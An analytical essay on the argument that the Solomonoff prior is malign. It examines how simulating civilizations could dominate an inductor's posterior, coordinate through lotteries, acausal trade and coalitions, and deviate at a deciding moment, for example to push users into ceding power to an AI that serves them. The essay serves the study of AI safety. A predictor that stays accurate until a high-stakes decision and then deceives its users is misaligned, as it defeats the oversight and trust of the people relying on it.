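Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a scheme that needs very little agreement. In it, a hundred universes have equal influence over a decision but want different things. Each acts with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise leaves the decision alone, so each can expect about a hundredth of the resources at stake. Xu suggests that this might be worthwhile if the resources are vast enough.

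Independent draws waste much of the prize, however. If 100 universes each act with a probability of 1 percent, the chance that none acts is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. The chance that exactly one acts is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99, also 37 percent. In the remaining 26 percent of cases, two or more act and interfere with each other. Each universe therefore wins outright 0.37 percent of the time, instead of the 1 percent it would get if exactly one always acted. Changing the probability doesn't help. At 2 percent, for example, there would be a single winner only 27 percent of the time.

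Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, analyzes a similar puzzle, adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter. If exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Their best strategy is for each to reply with probability one in four, which succeeds about 20 percent of the time. But if each letter carries a different number from 1 to 20, they can succeed every time if they all think of the same rule, such as "reply if your number is 5 or lower." Game theorists call such a rule a Schelling point, an option that stands out to people who can't confer.

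The manipulators could improve their lottery in the same way. They would need a list of the hundred universes in an order that everyone would think of, and a shared source of arbitrary numbers, such as the digits of pi. Details of the users' decision would determine which digits to read, and those digits would determine the winner. This would work only if all hundred made the same list.

The source of randomness also matters because the inductor counts all of a universe's histories. If a universe's draw depended on chance events in its physics, 1 percent of its histories would act in every decision. All hundred universes would then influence each decision with a hundredth of their weight, as evenly matched and opposed as before. The lottery would save them resources without choosing a winner. The digits of pi avoid this because they are the same in every history.

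The losers also have to cooperate. If they keep predicting accurately while the winner deviates, the winner holds only a hundredth of the combined weight, far less than the 44 percent that a lone deviator needed to reverse the users' choice in the earlier example. The other 99 therefore have to either stay out of the contest, so that the winner must outweigh only the intended model, or keep their weight and back the winner at the deciding moment. Staying out is simpler, because backing the winner requires each universe to know what any of the other 99 would want from this decision.

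### Bargaining early

In Christiano's story, the inhabitants of a civilization trying to influence the universal prior may conclude that their main competitors are other civilizations doing the same. He thinks it reasonably likely that these civilizations would all strike bargains early in their histories and use only enough resources to ensure that together they dominate the posterior.

In the contest model from the discussion of spending, ten equal rivals that keep such a bargain each net 9.4 percent of the prize. A rival that secretly breaks it does best by spending 14 percent of the prize, which gives it 83 percent of the weight.

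| | The other nine keep the bargain | The other nine compete |
|---|---|---|
| This one keeps it | 9.4% | almost nothing |
| This one competes | 69% | 1% |

Each rival gains more by competing, whatever the others do, yet all ten are worse off if they all compete than if they all cooperate. This is a prisoner's dilemma. People who make a bargain usually get around it by watching each other and punishing cheats, but manipulators in separate universes never find out whether anyone cheated.

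### Serving one merged set of goals

LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes a trade in which each party predicts what the other wants and does it, though it cannot affect the other and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. According to the article, the idea grew out of attempts to justify cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Xu suggests that manipulators could trade in this way to form collectives that push in one direction. Christiano expects civilizations to agree to use their influence to serve compromise values, though he describes this as a minority view.

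Such a coalition would instruct every member to push, at each deciding moment, for the outcome that best serves the merged goals, so nobody would need to know whose turn it was. Matolcsi's simulators want the users to cede power to an AI that would carry out such a merger in the users' universe. The merger would not by itself settle whether the users' own values are included.

A merger and a lottery are equally good for a civilization that values each extra galaxy as much as the last. A civilization that values its first galaxies most would rather have a guaranteed hundredth of the prize than a 1 percent chance of all of it. A merger can also give each civilization more than a hundredth, because different goals often need different things or are compatible. Oesterheld gives an exception in which one monarch wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of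 steel. They have nothing to trade, because any steel used for one goal is unavailable for the other. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare.

The members still have to agree on how much each goal counts. Oesterheld relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that if a group always favors one option over another when every member likes it at least as much, the group's goal must be a weighted sum of the members' goals. The theorem can't determine the weights, because the numbers that describe a member's preferences have no natural scale. Multiplying all of one member's numbers by a hundred describes the same preferences but would make that member count a hundred times as much in the sum.

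One common way to compare the parties' preferences is to rescale them all to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that some parties would then do worse than with no deal. If a beggar and a millionaire pool their resources and count equally, the millionaire gives up half the fortune and gets little in return. Oesterheld proposes instead that everyone should gain the same amount from the deal, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes.

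The universal prior already gives each civilization a weight, so rivals could instead divide the prize by weight. This can give a different result from dividing it for equal gains, as the next table shows for two manipulators in the contest model. If they make a deal instead of competing, they spend only on the leader's programs, which produce more weight for the same resources, and together they net 94 percent of the prize. Each cell gives the leader's gain first and the weaker rival's second.

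| How much longer the weaker rival's programs are | No deal | Deal divided by weight | Deal with equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 25%, 25% | 47%, 47% | 47%, 47% |
| 1 bit | 44%, 11% | 63%, 31% | 64%, 30% |
| 3 bits | 79%, 1% | 83%, 10% | 86%, 8% |
| 5 bits | 94%, 0 | 91%, 3% | 94%, 0 |

Division by weight and division by bargaining power give similar results for rivals of similar strength. A rival five bits behind wouldn't have competed at all, so the leader gains nothing by including it. Division by weight would still award that rival 3 percent, so the leader would do better to refuse. If bargaining power decides, a coalition includes only civilizations that could have caused its members trouble, and the many others with slightly longer programs get nothing.

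Oesterheld would include many more. In his theory, helping others is worthwhile because it makes similar reasoners elsewhere more likely to help you, so the ones you help don't have to be able to return the favor. A leader who excludes the weak should expect leaders on machines where it is weak to exclude it. In the earlier example, manipulator A has 97 percent of the manipulators' weight on machine U but 0.04 percent on machine V, where B is far ahead. A would therefore have reason to serve some of B's goals among users of U, in the hope that B does the same for A among users of V.

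The theory leaves out some civilizations that can't benefit from cooperating, because they care only about their own part of reality, nobody can work out what they want, or nobody else can advance their goals. Oesterheld allows cooperators to exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate on these terms at all, because no cooperator needs to fear that rule. Any narrower exclusion is risky, since it suggests that others are looking for excuses to exclude you.

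### Why anyone would keep the deal

The argument that this would be rational begins with another of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people, chosen because they think alike, must each decide in private whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other nineteen $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But if all twenty defect, each gets $5, and if all cooperate, each gets $38. Hofstadter argued that people who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same conclusion, and should therefore cooperate. He called this superrationality. Xu similarly appeals to functional decision theory, under which agents choose as if they were settling what everyone who reasons the same way will do. On that view, no universe in the lottery would cheat by acting every time, since the other 99 would cheat too.

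Rivals don't have to be exact copies of each other to cooperate. For two people, Oesterheld calculates the threshold by dividing what you give up by how much more likely your cooperation makes theirs. Cooperating is worthwhile if your gift to the other person is worth more than that. If the other person makes the same choice as you 80 percent of the time, your cooperation raises the probability of theirs from 0.2 to 0.8, so the gift has to be worth more than 1/0.6, or five thirds, of what you give up. A weak link is enough when there are many others. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents only 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more cooperators.

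That last step works because each agent's help adds to the total regardless of what the others do. Oesterheld considers this a natural assumption for agents in separate universes, which don't interact. Manipulators with the same target do interact, because their posterior shares have to add up to 1, and a single defector among ten can take 83 percent of the weight. Suppose that, with some probability, the other nine will do whatever one rival does, and that otherwise they are equally likely to all keep the bargain or all break it. With the gains in the bargaining table, keeping the bargain is worthwhile for that rival only if the probability that the others match its choice is above about 78 percent. The reasoning therefore gives B a much stronger reason to help A on some other machine than it gives ten rivals to stop outspending one another over one decision.

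What the parties know about themselves also matters. In one of Oesterheld's examples, people stand in a long line, and each can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. If nobody knows their position, cooperation makes sense, because the person before you is probably reasoning as you are. If everyone knows their position, the first person has nobody to receive money from and keeps the $2. The second can predict this and does the same, and the same reasoning can end cooperation all the way down the line. A manipulator that knows it leads on every common machine is in the first person's position. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to a policy before learning one's position, or to reason as if one had. This gives Christiano's early bargains another advantage, since a civilization that does not yet know how strong it is has more reason to accept an even-handed deal.

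Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defends acausal cooperation in a way that relies less on similarity. In the usual account, two civilizations simulate each other, so each simulation contains a simulation of the other side, and so on without end. Critch replies that proofs don't have this problem. Let x be the statement that every member serves the merged goals, and suppose each member serves them if it can prove the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true." If x is provable, then this conditional is provable too, so every member serves the merged goals and x is true. This argument proves the conditional, so the members do serve the merged goals. The underlying result is Payor's lemma, and its full proof takes six lines.

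The lemma requires each member to know the others' rules well enough to prove theorems about them. Programs that can read each other's code might manage this, but civilizations that evolved separately can't inspect one another. Critch also considers deals between pairs inefficient, because many reasoners at once can reward a civilization that provides what their whole population values. A civilization should therefore work out what that population would broadly agree on and act on it, as moral philosophers already try to do. It could also influence the result, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade.

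Critch's approach assumes that reasoners with very different origins will converge on some of the same norms. Critch thinks one likely norm is that a civilization should get some form of consent before sending copies of itself or its ideas into another civilization's surroundings. Manipulating an inductor's users would violate that norm, so if most civilizations accepted it, they would be agreeing not to manipulate anyone. But Critch doesn't think such norms bind everyone automatically, and any civilization that manipulates users is not following this one.

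In the LessWrong discussion *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, one participant calls for a theory of how much correlation an agent should assume between its own choices and those of an imperfect copy. Another objects that such trade assumes other universes exist in a way that makes trading with them desirable. This objection seems weaker for manipulators of the universal prior than for other traders. Manipulators already care about what happens in the users' universe, since they are trying to influence it. They also don't need to believe that a rival's universe is real, because the inductor gives the rival's program weight either way. They trade the behavior of programs that the same inductor is adding up.

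### Whether rivals can model one another

Wyeth doubts whether manipulators can reason about one another, since none of them can calculate the universal prior. That doubt applies to all of these schemes, because each manipulator's best plan depends on its rivals' weights, which are part of the prior.

A civilization that finds a program for a rival's universe knows that the rival has at least that program's weight, but it generally can't rule out a shorter program that would give the rival more. This undermines division by weight, because every member can claim to have more weight than anyone has yet discovered. It also undermines the improved lottery if the list ranks universes by the lengths of their programs, because two universes that disagree about the order may both think they have won.

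How serious this is depends on how precisely the rivals need to know one another. Oesterheld argues that a cooperator can try to help the population as a whole without identifying any particular member. A slightly wrong guess about the values of evolved civilizations still helps somebody if those values are spread over a continuous region, but it helps nobody if they form small, widely separated clusters. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, though Oesterheld expects at least a few civilizations to have values between the clusters.

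Manipulators would be much better placed than humans to find out what their rivals value. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* makes the similar point that future civilizations in general will know much more about what other values exist. The kind of civilization Christiano describes has simulated astronomical numbers of others, so it could learn roughly how common different goals are even if it couldn't calculate any rival's exact weight. I expect Wyeth's obstacle to prevent precise bargains more often than rough ones, such as "everyone counts equally" or "push for whatever most civilizations want."

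### Free riders, commitments and threats

A civilization can profit from a coalition without cheating, by declining to join. In the contest model, if nine of ten manipulators form a coalition and one stays out, each side spends a quarter of the prize and nets a quarter. The outsider keeps its 25 percent, compared with the 9.4 percent it would have had inside, while the nine split theirs and get 2.8 percent each. Any of the nine could then leave and get 11 percent. Members continue to gain by leaving until all ten are competing and get 1 percent each. If the others always stay together when someone leaves, a coalition of everyone holds only when there are three manipulators or fewer.

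Oesterheld is not very worried about free riders, because cooperation still pays off as long as enough others' decisions are correlated with yours. This holds for benefits that members hand out, which they can withhold from known non-cooperators. An outsider competing for posterior share does more harm, because it takes weight away from the members.

The coalition could prevent departures by promising to dissolve as soon as anyone leaves. Anyone who left would then get 1 percent instead of 25. But once someone has left, the remaining nine would do better to stay together, so the promise deters only members who believe the others have bound themselves to keep it.

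A rival can also use such a commitment to demand more than an equal share. Two equal rivals could agree to take 47 percent each. If one commits to competing unless it gets 65 percent, the other does best by accepting the remaining 29 percent, since it would get only 25 percent from competing. If both make this commitment, they compete and get 25 percent each. The temptation grows with the number of rivals. If ten rivals would each get 1 percent from open competition, nine might accept slightly more than that, leaving almost 85 percent for the one that committed.

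This creates a race to commit first. Events in separate universes have no common clock, so who is "first" depends on who predicts whom. A civilization that commits without studying its rivals leaves the more careful ones to adapt to it, so the race rewards haste. Oesterheld's reasoning provides a partial answer. A civilization that looks for a commitment favoring itself should expect similar reasoners to do the same, and the likely result is that everybody commits and nobody gives way. This should restrain rivals who think alike, but not a civilization that commits before it has thought about any of this.

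Threats raise a similar difficulty. In a reply to a commenter, Wyeth suggested that threats against an inductor's users may stay credible for longer than promises, because users notice when a promised reward fails to arrive, but a simulator has to carry out a threat only if they disobey. Another commenter proposed refusing to give in on principle, since simulators would bother to manipulate an agent only if it would give in. A critic answered that an agent can't decide to disregard its own beliefs about what will happen, which come from its prior.

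Refusing to yield to threats seems to work better between rival manipulators than it does for users, because a rival doesn't rely on the threatener's broadcasts for its picture of the world. One manipulator would instead threaten to use weight to oppose another's goals in decisions elsewhere. The threatener loses something by doing this and gains nothing if the victim never yields. But the threatener has to know that its victim won't yield, so this protection also depends on rivals being able to model one another.

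### War within a universe

A commenter on Xu's post expected an "intergalactic war over what string to output" between rivals in the same universe. Xu's answer relied partly on acausal trade, but rivals in the same universe can negotiate directly. Unlike rivals in separate universes, they can also watch each other's broadcasts. They could agree to let each faction choose the message for certain decisions, and they would all see if anyone sent something else.

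Universes that fail to settle such disputes also lose weight in the prior. If factions fight so fiercely that only one history in a thousand produces a coherent broadcast, their universe loses about 10 bits of weight compared with a peaceful one of equal description length. The most influential universes would therefore tend to be ones that had already settled their internal disputes. That is mildly encouraging for coalitions between universes, since their members would have experience with compromise.

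### Randomizing the universal machine

Xu considers a defense in which users let very precise details of their own history determine which universal machine they use. To keep targeting only users whose machine suits them, manipulators would have to simulate that history in enough detail to predict the machine. If they can't, no single civilization has a large lead, and Xu hopes that none would care about the decision.

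Xu assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true for every universe, and that the users choose their details carefully. A manipulator must reproduce the data that the inductor sees or lose its weight, so basing the choice of machine on those data wouldn't keep it secret. The choice has to depend on something that the inductor never observes and that a rough simulation would get wrong.

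The other assumption is that the manipulators can't coordinate. Suppose randomizing leaves a thousand of them, each with a hundredth of the intended model's weight, so that together they hold 91 percent of the posterior. The users face the same choice as before, between an action with a 90 percent chance of going well and one with a 10 percent chance. They choose the worse action only if the manipulators who favor it outweigh the other manipulators by more than 8 percent of the manipulators' total weight.

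If each manipulator picks a side at random, the typical imbalance is about 3 percent, and the users choose badly less than 1 percent of the time, even though the manipulators still hold most of the weight. If all thousand instead push for the worse action, the inductor assigns it a 92 percent chance of going well and the better action 8 percent.

The coalition doesn't have to include all thousand rivals. If a hundred agree to support the worse action and the other nine hundred pick sides at random, the users choose that action about three times in four.

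## Whether the resulting influence is harmful or only foreign

The universal prior is malign only if programs that run other universes end up with most of an inductor's posterior weight and the inhabitants of those universes use that weight against the inductor's users. The many bits needed to specify a camera's location, the large number of possible manipulators and the resources they spend are all reasons to expect these programs to get a lot of weight, but they aren't reasons to expect harm.

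One proposed definition can count an agent as malign when it is only foreign. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests comparing the real world with one in which an agent with different goals simulates the users' observations to manipulate their prior. The agent counts as malign if its world has more posterior weight than the real one. But an agent could meet this definition with a millionth of the posterior, and so have almost no effect, if the intended model had even less and accurate foreign programs had the rest.

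### How much weight is available for harm

Let m be the foreign share of the posterior, and let h be the fraction of foreign weight that stays accurate at the deciding moment, meaning that it gives the same probabilities as the intended model. The weight that could harm the users is then

w = m × (1 − h).

This weight limits how bad a decision anyone can cause. Suppose the users choose between two actions, and the intended model gives the better one a chance of going well that is g higher than the other's. The accurate weight gives the better action a lead of (1 − w) × g. The remaining weight, w, can reduce that lead by at most w, which happens if the programs holding it predict with certainty that the better action will go badly and the worse one well. The users therefore choose wrongly only if g is smaller than w / (1 − w). The table gives this limit for a case in which foreign programs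 hold practically all of the posterior.

| Foreign weight that stays accurate | Weight available for harm | Largest gap that the rest can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 50% or more | any |
| 55.6% | 44.4% | 80 points |
| 80% | 20% | 25 points |
| 90% | 10% | 11 points |
| 99% | 1% | 1 point |

The earlier choice was between an action with a 90 percent chance of going well and one with a 10 percent chance, a gap of 80 percentage points. If 56 percent of the foreign weight stays accurate, that choice is safe even if all the other manipulators act as one coalition.

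Accurate weights protect users less when they ask an open question, such as which program to run next, and take the most likely answer. Suppose the intended model spreads its probability evenly over 99 good programs and gives almost none to a program that serves the manipulators. Each good program then gets about 1 percent of the posterior, so a coalition of manipulators with 2 percent can get its own program chosen.

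The users can't work out h from their records. Every program that still has any weight has matched the same data, and a civilization waiting for its deciding moment looks exactly like one that will never deviate. Estimating h means comparing description lengths again, this time among foreign programs. If the accurate ones together have the weight of a program d bits shorter than the manipulators', then

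h = 1 / (1 + 2^(−d)).

If the accurate programs lead by 3 bits, they get 89 percent of the weight, and if they trail by 10 bits, they get 0.1 percent. The 80-point choice is safe once they lead by a third of a bit.

### Civilizations that stay accurate

The civilizations that Christiano expected to "play it straight" might do so to survive. They may believe, like the inhabitants in Cohen's argument, that they exist only because their output has matched someone's data. If so, people who wanted to keep their world running would greatly outnumber those who would end it for a chance to change something elsewhere.

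Cohen's estimate of 5 bits for the decision to deviate would make h 97 percent among civilizations that try to shape their output. The other 3 percent could reverse only a gap of about 3 points. But his range for this step was 1 to 12 bits. At 1 bit, half of these civilizations would deviate, and if they acted together they could reverse any choice.

Christiano thought the survival motive rested on a misunderstanding, because if the users only reason about the prior, no universe stops when its output is wrong. He also saw no reason to treat broadcasting and deviating as separate decisions, since a civilization that makes the effort to imitate important data presumably wants influence. If so, h is close to zero among civilizations that broadcast.

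The belief could protect the users even if it were false, because an accurate prediction is equally useful whatever the motive behind it. But these civilizations have had billions of years to study the prior, plenty of time to notice the mistake, so survival seems a weak reason to expect much honesty from them.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu argues that the programs that do best at any prediction task are disproportionately likely to contain beings who want to do well at it. When the task informs an important decision, these beings want to predict well in order to gain influence. Few would want influence over a trivial decision, but some civilizations might have another motive, which is that they value good prediction for its own sake. These civilizations could also concentrate on the versions of the prior that favor them.

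Civilizations that want to predict everything would have the most weight at unimportant decisions. Xu estimates that manipulators who ignore those decisions gain about 10 bits, or a factor of about 1,000 in weight, at each important one. If the two kinds of civilization were equally common and otherwise alike, those that want to predict everything would have about 0.1 percent of the foreign weight at important decisions.

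Xu isn't sure that even these civilizations are harmless, since they might want to make the users' world more predictable, and warns that such guesses about preferences are error-prone. Suppose the users are choosing between a lively future and a dull one, and the dull one would reduce the civilization's loss by 0.01 bits on each later observation. If the civilization lowers its forecast for the lively future from a correct 90 percent to 10 percent and the users choose that future anyway, the false forecast adds about 2.5 bits of loss on average. If they choose the dull future instead, nobody tests the forecast, and the civilization saves one bit of loss every hundred observations. So a civilization that only wants a good score has a reason to lie, unlike one that wants all its forecasts to be true.

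### Cohen's program without a civilization

Cohen's direct program applies the manipulators' filter for important data without any manipulators. It would sample possible universes according to the prior, discard those in which nobody uses the prior for an important decision, and output the data that decision makers observe in the rest. It runs many universes besides the users' own, so its weight is foreign, but nobody in it plans to deviate.

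Cohen estimated how many bits each approach takes. He gave each estimate a range with a 50% chance of containing the figure he would reach after another hour's thought. The range for all five steps is the sum of the separate ranges.

| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization arises | 18 bits | 10 to 50 |
| Its program hasn't yet begun its output | 18 bits | 10 to 30 |
| The inhabitants guess a channel they can control | 40 bits | 18 to 150 |
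| They decide to broadcast the data of important predictors | 15 bits | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 bits | 1 to 12 |
| All five steps | 96 bits | 47 to 277 |
| The direct program | 30 bits | 18 to 100 |

Both totals leave out the bits needed to pick out the users' data from all the important data, because that number is the same for both approaches. The difference of 66 bits, or 51 with Cohen's later figure for the channel, would make h practically 100 percent.

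The ranges allow anything from a 53-bit lead for the manipulators to a 259-bit lead for the direct program. Cohen added that the ranges were correlated, so the true figures would tend to be high or low together. That makes both extremes unlikely, since each pairs a short description of one approach with a long description of the other.

The 30-bit figure seems the most doubtful. There are only about a billion programs of that length, and Cohen didn't know how to write the filter as one of them. He expected a short version to exist because the idea is simple to state. But the English statement is short only because readers already know what words like "important" and "decision" mean, and a program has to define them.

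The direct program might also be open to manipulation. In Wei Dai's version of the argument, manipulators build physical copies of the users' world. A search for people making important decisions would find people in the copies as well as in the original, unless it could detect that decisions made in a copy have few consequences.

### Whether a manipulated version is always simpler

Christiano gave two reasons to expect programs with manipulators to outweigh the direct one. One was that describing the prior in its own language requires something like an interpreter, and he thought even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes one can write in that language.

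Cohen replied that civilizations face the same overhead, because an advanced civilization can arise only in a universe that supports general computation. He expected universes that organize themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as those that organize themselves into life. This reply seems too quick because the direct program needs one particular computation, which may be unlikely even if many universes compute something. Manipulators carry out the right computation because it serves their goals, so the program doesn't have to specify it.

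Christiano's other reason was that searching for patterns a civilization can create on purpose should be simpler. A program could look for the string that occurs most often, or for the most energetic events, without any notion of a decision. He proposed comparing the direct program with one that scans many universes for patterns civilizations create in order to be found. The scanning program doesn't rely on the inhabitants of one universe guessing the right channel, so it avoids the first three steps in the table and much of the fourth.

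Cohen agreed that this would save a good deal, but he thought the program would still have to combine the patterns it found, or decide which took precedence, and then turn a physical arrangement into bits. He also pointed out that a broader category isn't always easier to search for. A program that finds prime numbers is probably shorter than one that finds numbers with fewer than six factors, even though every prime has fewer than six factors.

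He estimated that the two searches differed in length by 8 to 15 bits but left open which was shorter. The direct program has 0.4 percent of their combined weight if the search for deliberate patterns is 8 bits shorter, and 99.6 percent if that search is 8 bits longer. Christiano likewise expected manipulators to control either every important prediction or only a tiny fraction of them, unless the lengths were very close.

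Even if the search for patterns is shorter, some of its weight could go to accurate predictions, because it would also find the broadcasts of honest civilizations.

### How competition could reduce the harm

A manipulator loses weight whenever the users observe that its prediction was wrong, as the error bound implies, and accurate foreign predictors gain part of that weight. Suppose the accurate predictors start with 10 percent of the posterior, manipulators hold the rest, and a tenth of the remaining manipulators deviate and drop out at each decision. The accurate predictors then have half of the weight after 21 decisions and 90 percent after 42. A lone manipulator could avoid this by waiting for the one decision it cares about most. Rivals with many different targets can't all wait, because some of them care about early decisions. This process doesn't protect decisions whose results the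 users never see.

Accurate predictors also don't need to coordinate, because they all give the same forecast. Suppose a hundred manipulators together hold 90 percent of the posterior and each wants the users to run a different program, while the accurate weight strongly favors one good program. The good program gets nearly 10 percent and each manipulator's program gets 0.9 percent, so the users choose the good one. On a yes-or-no question, where half of the manipulators might happen to agree, the same accurate weight would be much less reliable.

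Manipulators whose aims are unrelated to the users' interests also do less damage than hostile ones, because they would favor the better of two actions about half the time. In the 90 to 10 choice, users who always took the better action would succeed 90 percent of the time. Users would succeed about half the time if manipulators with unrelated aims controlled their choices, and 10 percent of the time if the manipulators consistently wanted the worse action. If the manipulators' aims are scattered, the users make many bad decisions, but nobody steers them toward a particular future.

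A broad compromise among competing civilizations might include some of what the people using the universal prior value. Xu discusses a desperate measure, suggested by Christiano, in which humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function (a formal statement of goals) and lets it control the entire future. The function would probably represent the goals of some simulated universe, but Xu adds that it might contain a fraction of human values if civilizations in different universes had merged their goals.

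Whether merging the manipulators' goals would be good for the users depends on the users' prospects without it. Suppose the merged goals devote a thousandth of the users' universe to things the users value. Users who had an even chance of a good future on their own would lose almost everything. If their chance were one in ten thousand, they would be ten times better off, assuming they value resources in proportion to the amount. A lone manipulator would have no reason to give them even that much. But the users have very little bargaining power, so the merged goals would probably include their values only if similar civilizations elsewhere had joined the coalition.

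Matolcsi wouldn't want to shut simulators out completely and would gladly make deals that left humanity a fair share. The Oracle's users get no such deal, because they give up their future for a single favorable observation.

One commenter on Xu's post saw the influence as a benefit, arguing that anyone who wants to have the right values should be glad to learn the values of agents in many possible universes and adjust their own accordingly. Xu agreed that this might be an advantage for people who believe in objective moral truths. On that view, more competitors would provide a better sample of values. But manipulators broadcast whatever will get the prior's users to act, which may not reflect what the manipulators believe is right.

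Some civilizations might also choose not to manipulate the prior. nostalgebraist argued that civilizations which rely on something like the universal prior could be manipulated as well as manipulate others. If they all reason alike, a civilization that decides to manipulate others is in effect deciding that others will manipulate it. If everyone refused to use the prior for decisions, as Xu suggests they might, manipulating it would not influence any decisions.

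Both ideas fail if some users never think of the danger. Xu mentions universes with so much computing power that people could start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thought of it. Manipulators could target those users without fear of being manipulated in return.

### How competition could increase the harm

Each additional rival reduces the posterior share of the intended model, which is the only source of predictions that the users know to be accurate. The table shows the combined share of the intended model and the accurate foreign predictors.

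| Foreign weight as a multiple of the intended model's | If none of it is accurate | If 10% is accurate | If 60% is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10% | 60% |

As foreign weight grows, the share of total weight on accurate predictions falls toward h, the accurate share of the foreign weight alone. Rivals therefore remove nearly all of the users' protection if almost every foreign civilization deviates, but they do limited damage if most stay accurate, even with a million times the intended model's weight.

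Xu compares the argument to an existence claim. Most civilizations may be too complicated or not interested, but the prior is malign if even one simple universe contains a civilization that wants to influence ours. This becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. If one civilization in a thousand wants to influence our universe, a group of a thousand has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of ten thousand is practically certain to.

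One universe willing to deviate may be enough to outweigh the intended model, but it won't necessarily have most of the posterior. Xu says that the universe has to be simple relative to the other programs that predict equally well, including accurate foreign ones. Suppose ten thousand equally weighted civilizations all broadcast the users' data and ten of them are willing to deviate. Those ten have only 0.1 percent of the foreign weight, so they can barely affect the predictions.

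Xu's argument is much stronger if civilizations that don't want influence never broadcast. Their programs would then fail to match the users' data and drop out, leaving only the programs of civilizations that do want influence. Competition makes this more likely, because rivals have to use resources to keep their share. A civilization that wants the users' universe has much more reason to use them than one that is indifferent to what the users decide. Accurate civilizations may therefore become rare where the contest takes the most resources. Cohen's direct program would remain, since it uses no resources to compete.

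Coalitions add to the danger because they can direct their members' combined weight toward one answer. Rivals acting separately seldom do as much damage as w allows, since they partly offset one another, but a coalition of all of them can do that much at every decision. Simulators with unrelated aims are also dangerous when the users ask whether to cede power to an AI that serves the simulators, since nearly all of them want the same answer.

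### Whether believing in simulators is a mistake

The arguments above assume that the intended model is the standard of accuracy. Wyeth used to doubt that an inductor that departs from this model is under attack. Wyeth thought that reasoning with the universal prior was correct, so its probabilities should track reality. If the prior gives significant probability to a simulation whose creators will interfere, its users should take that possibility seriously too. A commenter on Xu's post similarly took the argument to show that "reality itself is malign," and would keep the prior and build agents that can cope with possibly living in a simulation.

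Wyeth moved away from this view after conversations with other researchers at a conference. The prior does not depend on whether its data reach a thinking thing, and this now seemed unreasonable to Wyeth because anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it. An inductor would be surprised to find itself "running inside of a robot," and this misplaced surprise could lead it to strange conclusions. Wyeth thinks people should expect that somebody could exploit such a flaw.

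The flaw would matter a great deal in the invented example from the start of the discussion, where a 200-bit address for the camera put the manipulators 60 bits ahead of the intended model. A predictor that assumed its data reach a decision maker would need a shorter address. If the address were more than 60 bits shorter, the intended model would lead. The manipulators' original lead would then have come entirely from a gap in the prior, not from any evidence that simulators exist.

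Vanessa Kosoy traces the flaw to "bridge rules," the part of a hypothesis that specifies which events in the world are the agent's own observations. Kosoy has developed a theory of induction that doesn't need them, and says that without them malign hypotheses lose their astronomical advantage but don't disappear. Christiano agreed that this removes one of their advantages, but he didn't think it solved the problem.

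The flaw may have little effect in practice, because no robot could run the universal prior, and Wyeth isn't sure the argument applies to the approximation a robot would have to use.

Matolcsi gives two reasons why following the Oracle could be a mistake even if its belief were correct. The first is that the Oracle and the users have different evidence. The Oracle may well be in a simulation that leaves out everybody else, but a farmer whose planet it has just handed to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence oracles. Given the farmer's evidence, the real world or some quite different simulation is more likely. Kosoy made the same point about a milkmaid in the allegory of the summoned being. Wyeth's earlier reasoning therefore fails, because users can accept that their inductor is right about its own situation without adopting its conclusion about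 theirs.

Matolcsi considers the other reason more important. The users asked the Oracle for probabilities, but they care about expected value, which also depends on how much is at stake in each case. In the real world, a decision about the aliens affects a large part of the universe, whereas in a simulation that uses little compute, it affects only what the simulators chose to include.

In the earlier invented version of the story, the Oracle assigned a 99.9 percent probability to being in a simulation, and it predicted a 40 percent chance of approval after a war and 60 percent after a concession. If a million times as much is at stake in the real world as in a simulation, the 0.1 percent chance that the situation is real counts about a thousand times as much as the 99.9 percent chance that it is simulated. With this weighting, the chance of approval is about 90 percent after a war and 10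 percent after a concession, as it was before anyone considered simulators.

The correction would be weaker if some simulations were very large, or if simulators could reward people in their own universe. Matolcsi accepts this, but considers the offer of such a reward a fair deal that the users should take into account, since it would give them something they value. One commenter suggested building an oracle whose goal is to give accurate answers to its makers in the real world, so that how well it did in simulations wouldn't count toward that goal.

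Christiano argued in a comment on Xu's post that malign programs can dominate an agent's predictions of its own experiences without dominating what the agent cares about, so an agent that chooses policies by their consequences can largely ignore them. But if the agent learns what to care about by induction from its experiences, for example by modeling a person, the programs can influence its goals directly.

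### Four outcomes for one decision

The table uses the 90 to 10 choice again. Foreign programs hold 99.9 percent of the posterior in every case. The dominant manipulator and the coalition both want the worse action.

| Who holds the foreign weight | Forecast for the better action | Forecast for the worse action | Result for the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant manipulator | 0.1% | 99.9% | They choose the worse action, and nothing they value need survive |
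| A hundred scattered rivals of equal weight | usually 40% to 60% | usually 40% to 60% | They choose the worse action 46 percent of the time |
| A coalition of rivals | 0.1% | 99.9% | They choose the worse action, though the merged goals might include some of theirs |
| Accurate foreign predictors | 90% | 10% | They choose the better action |
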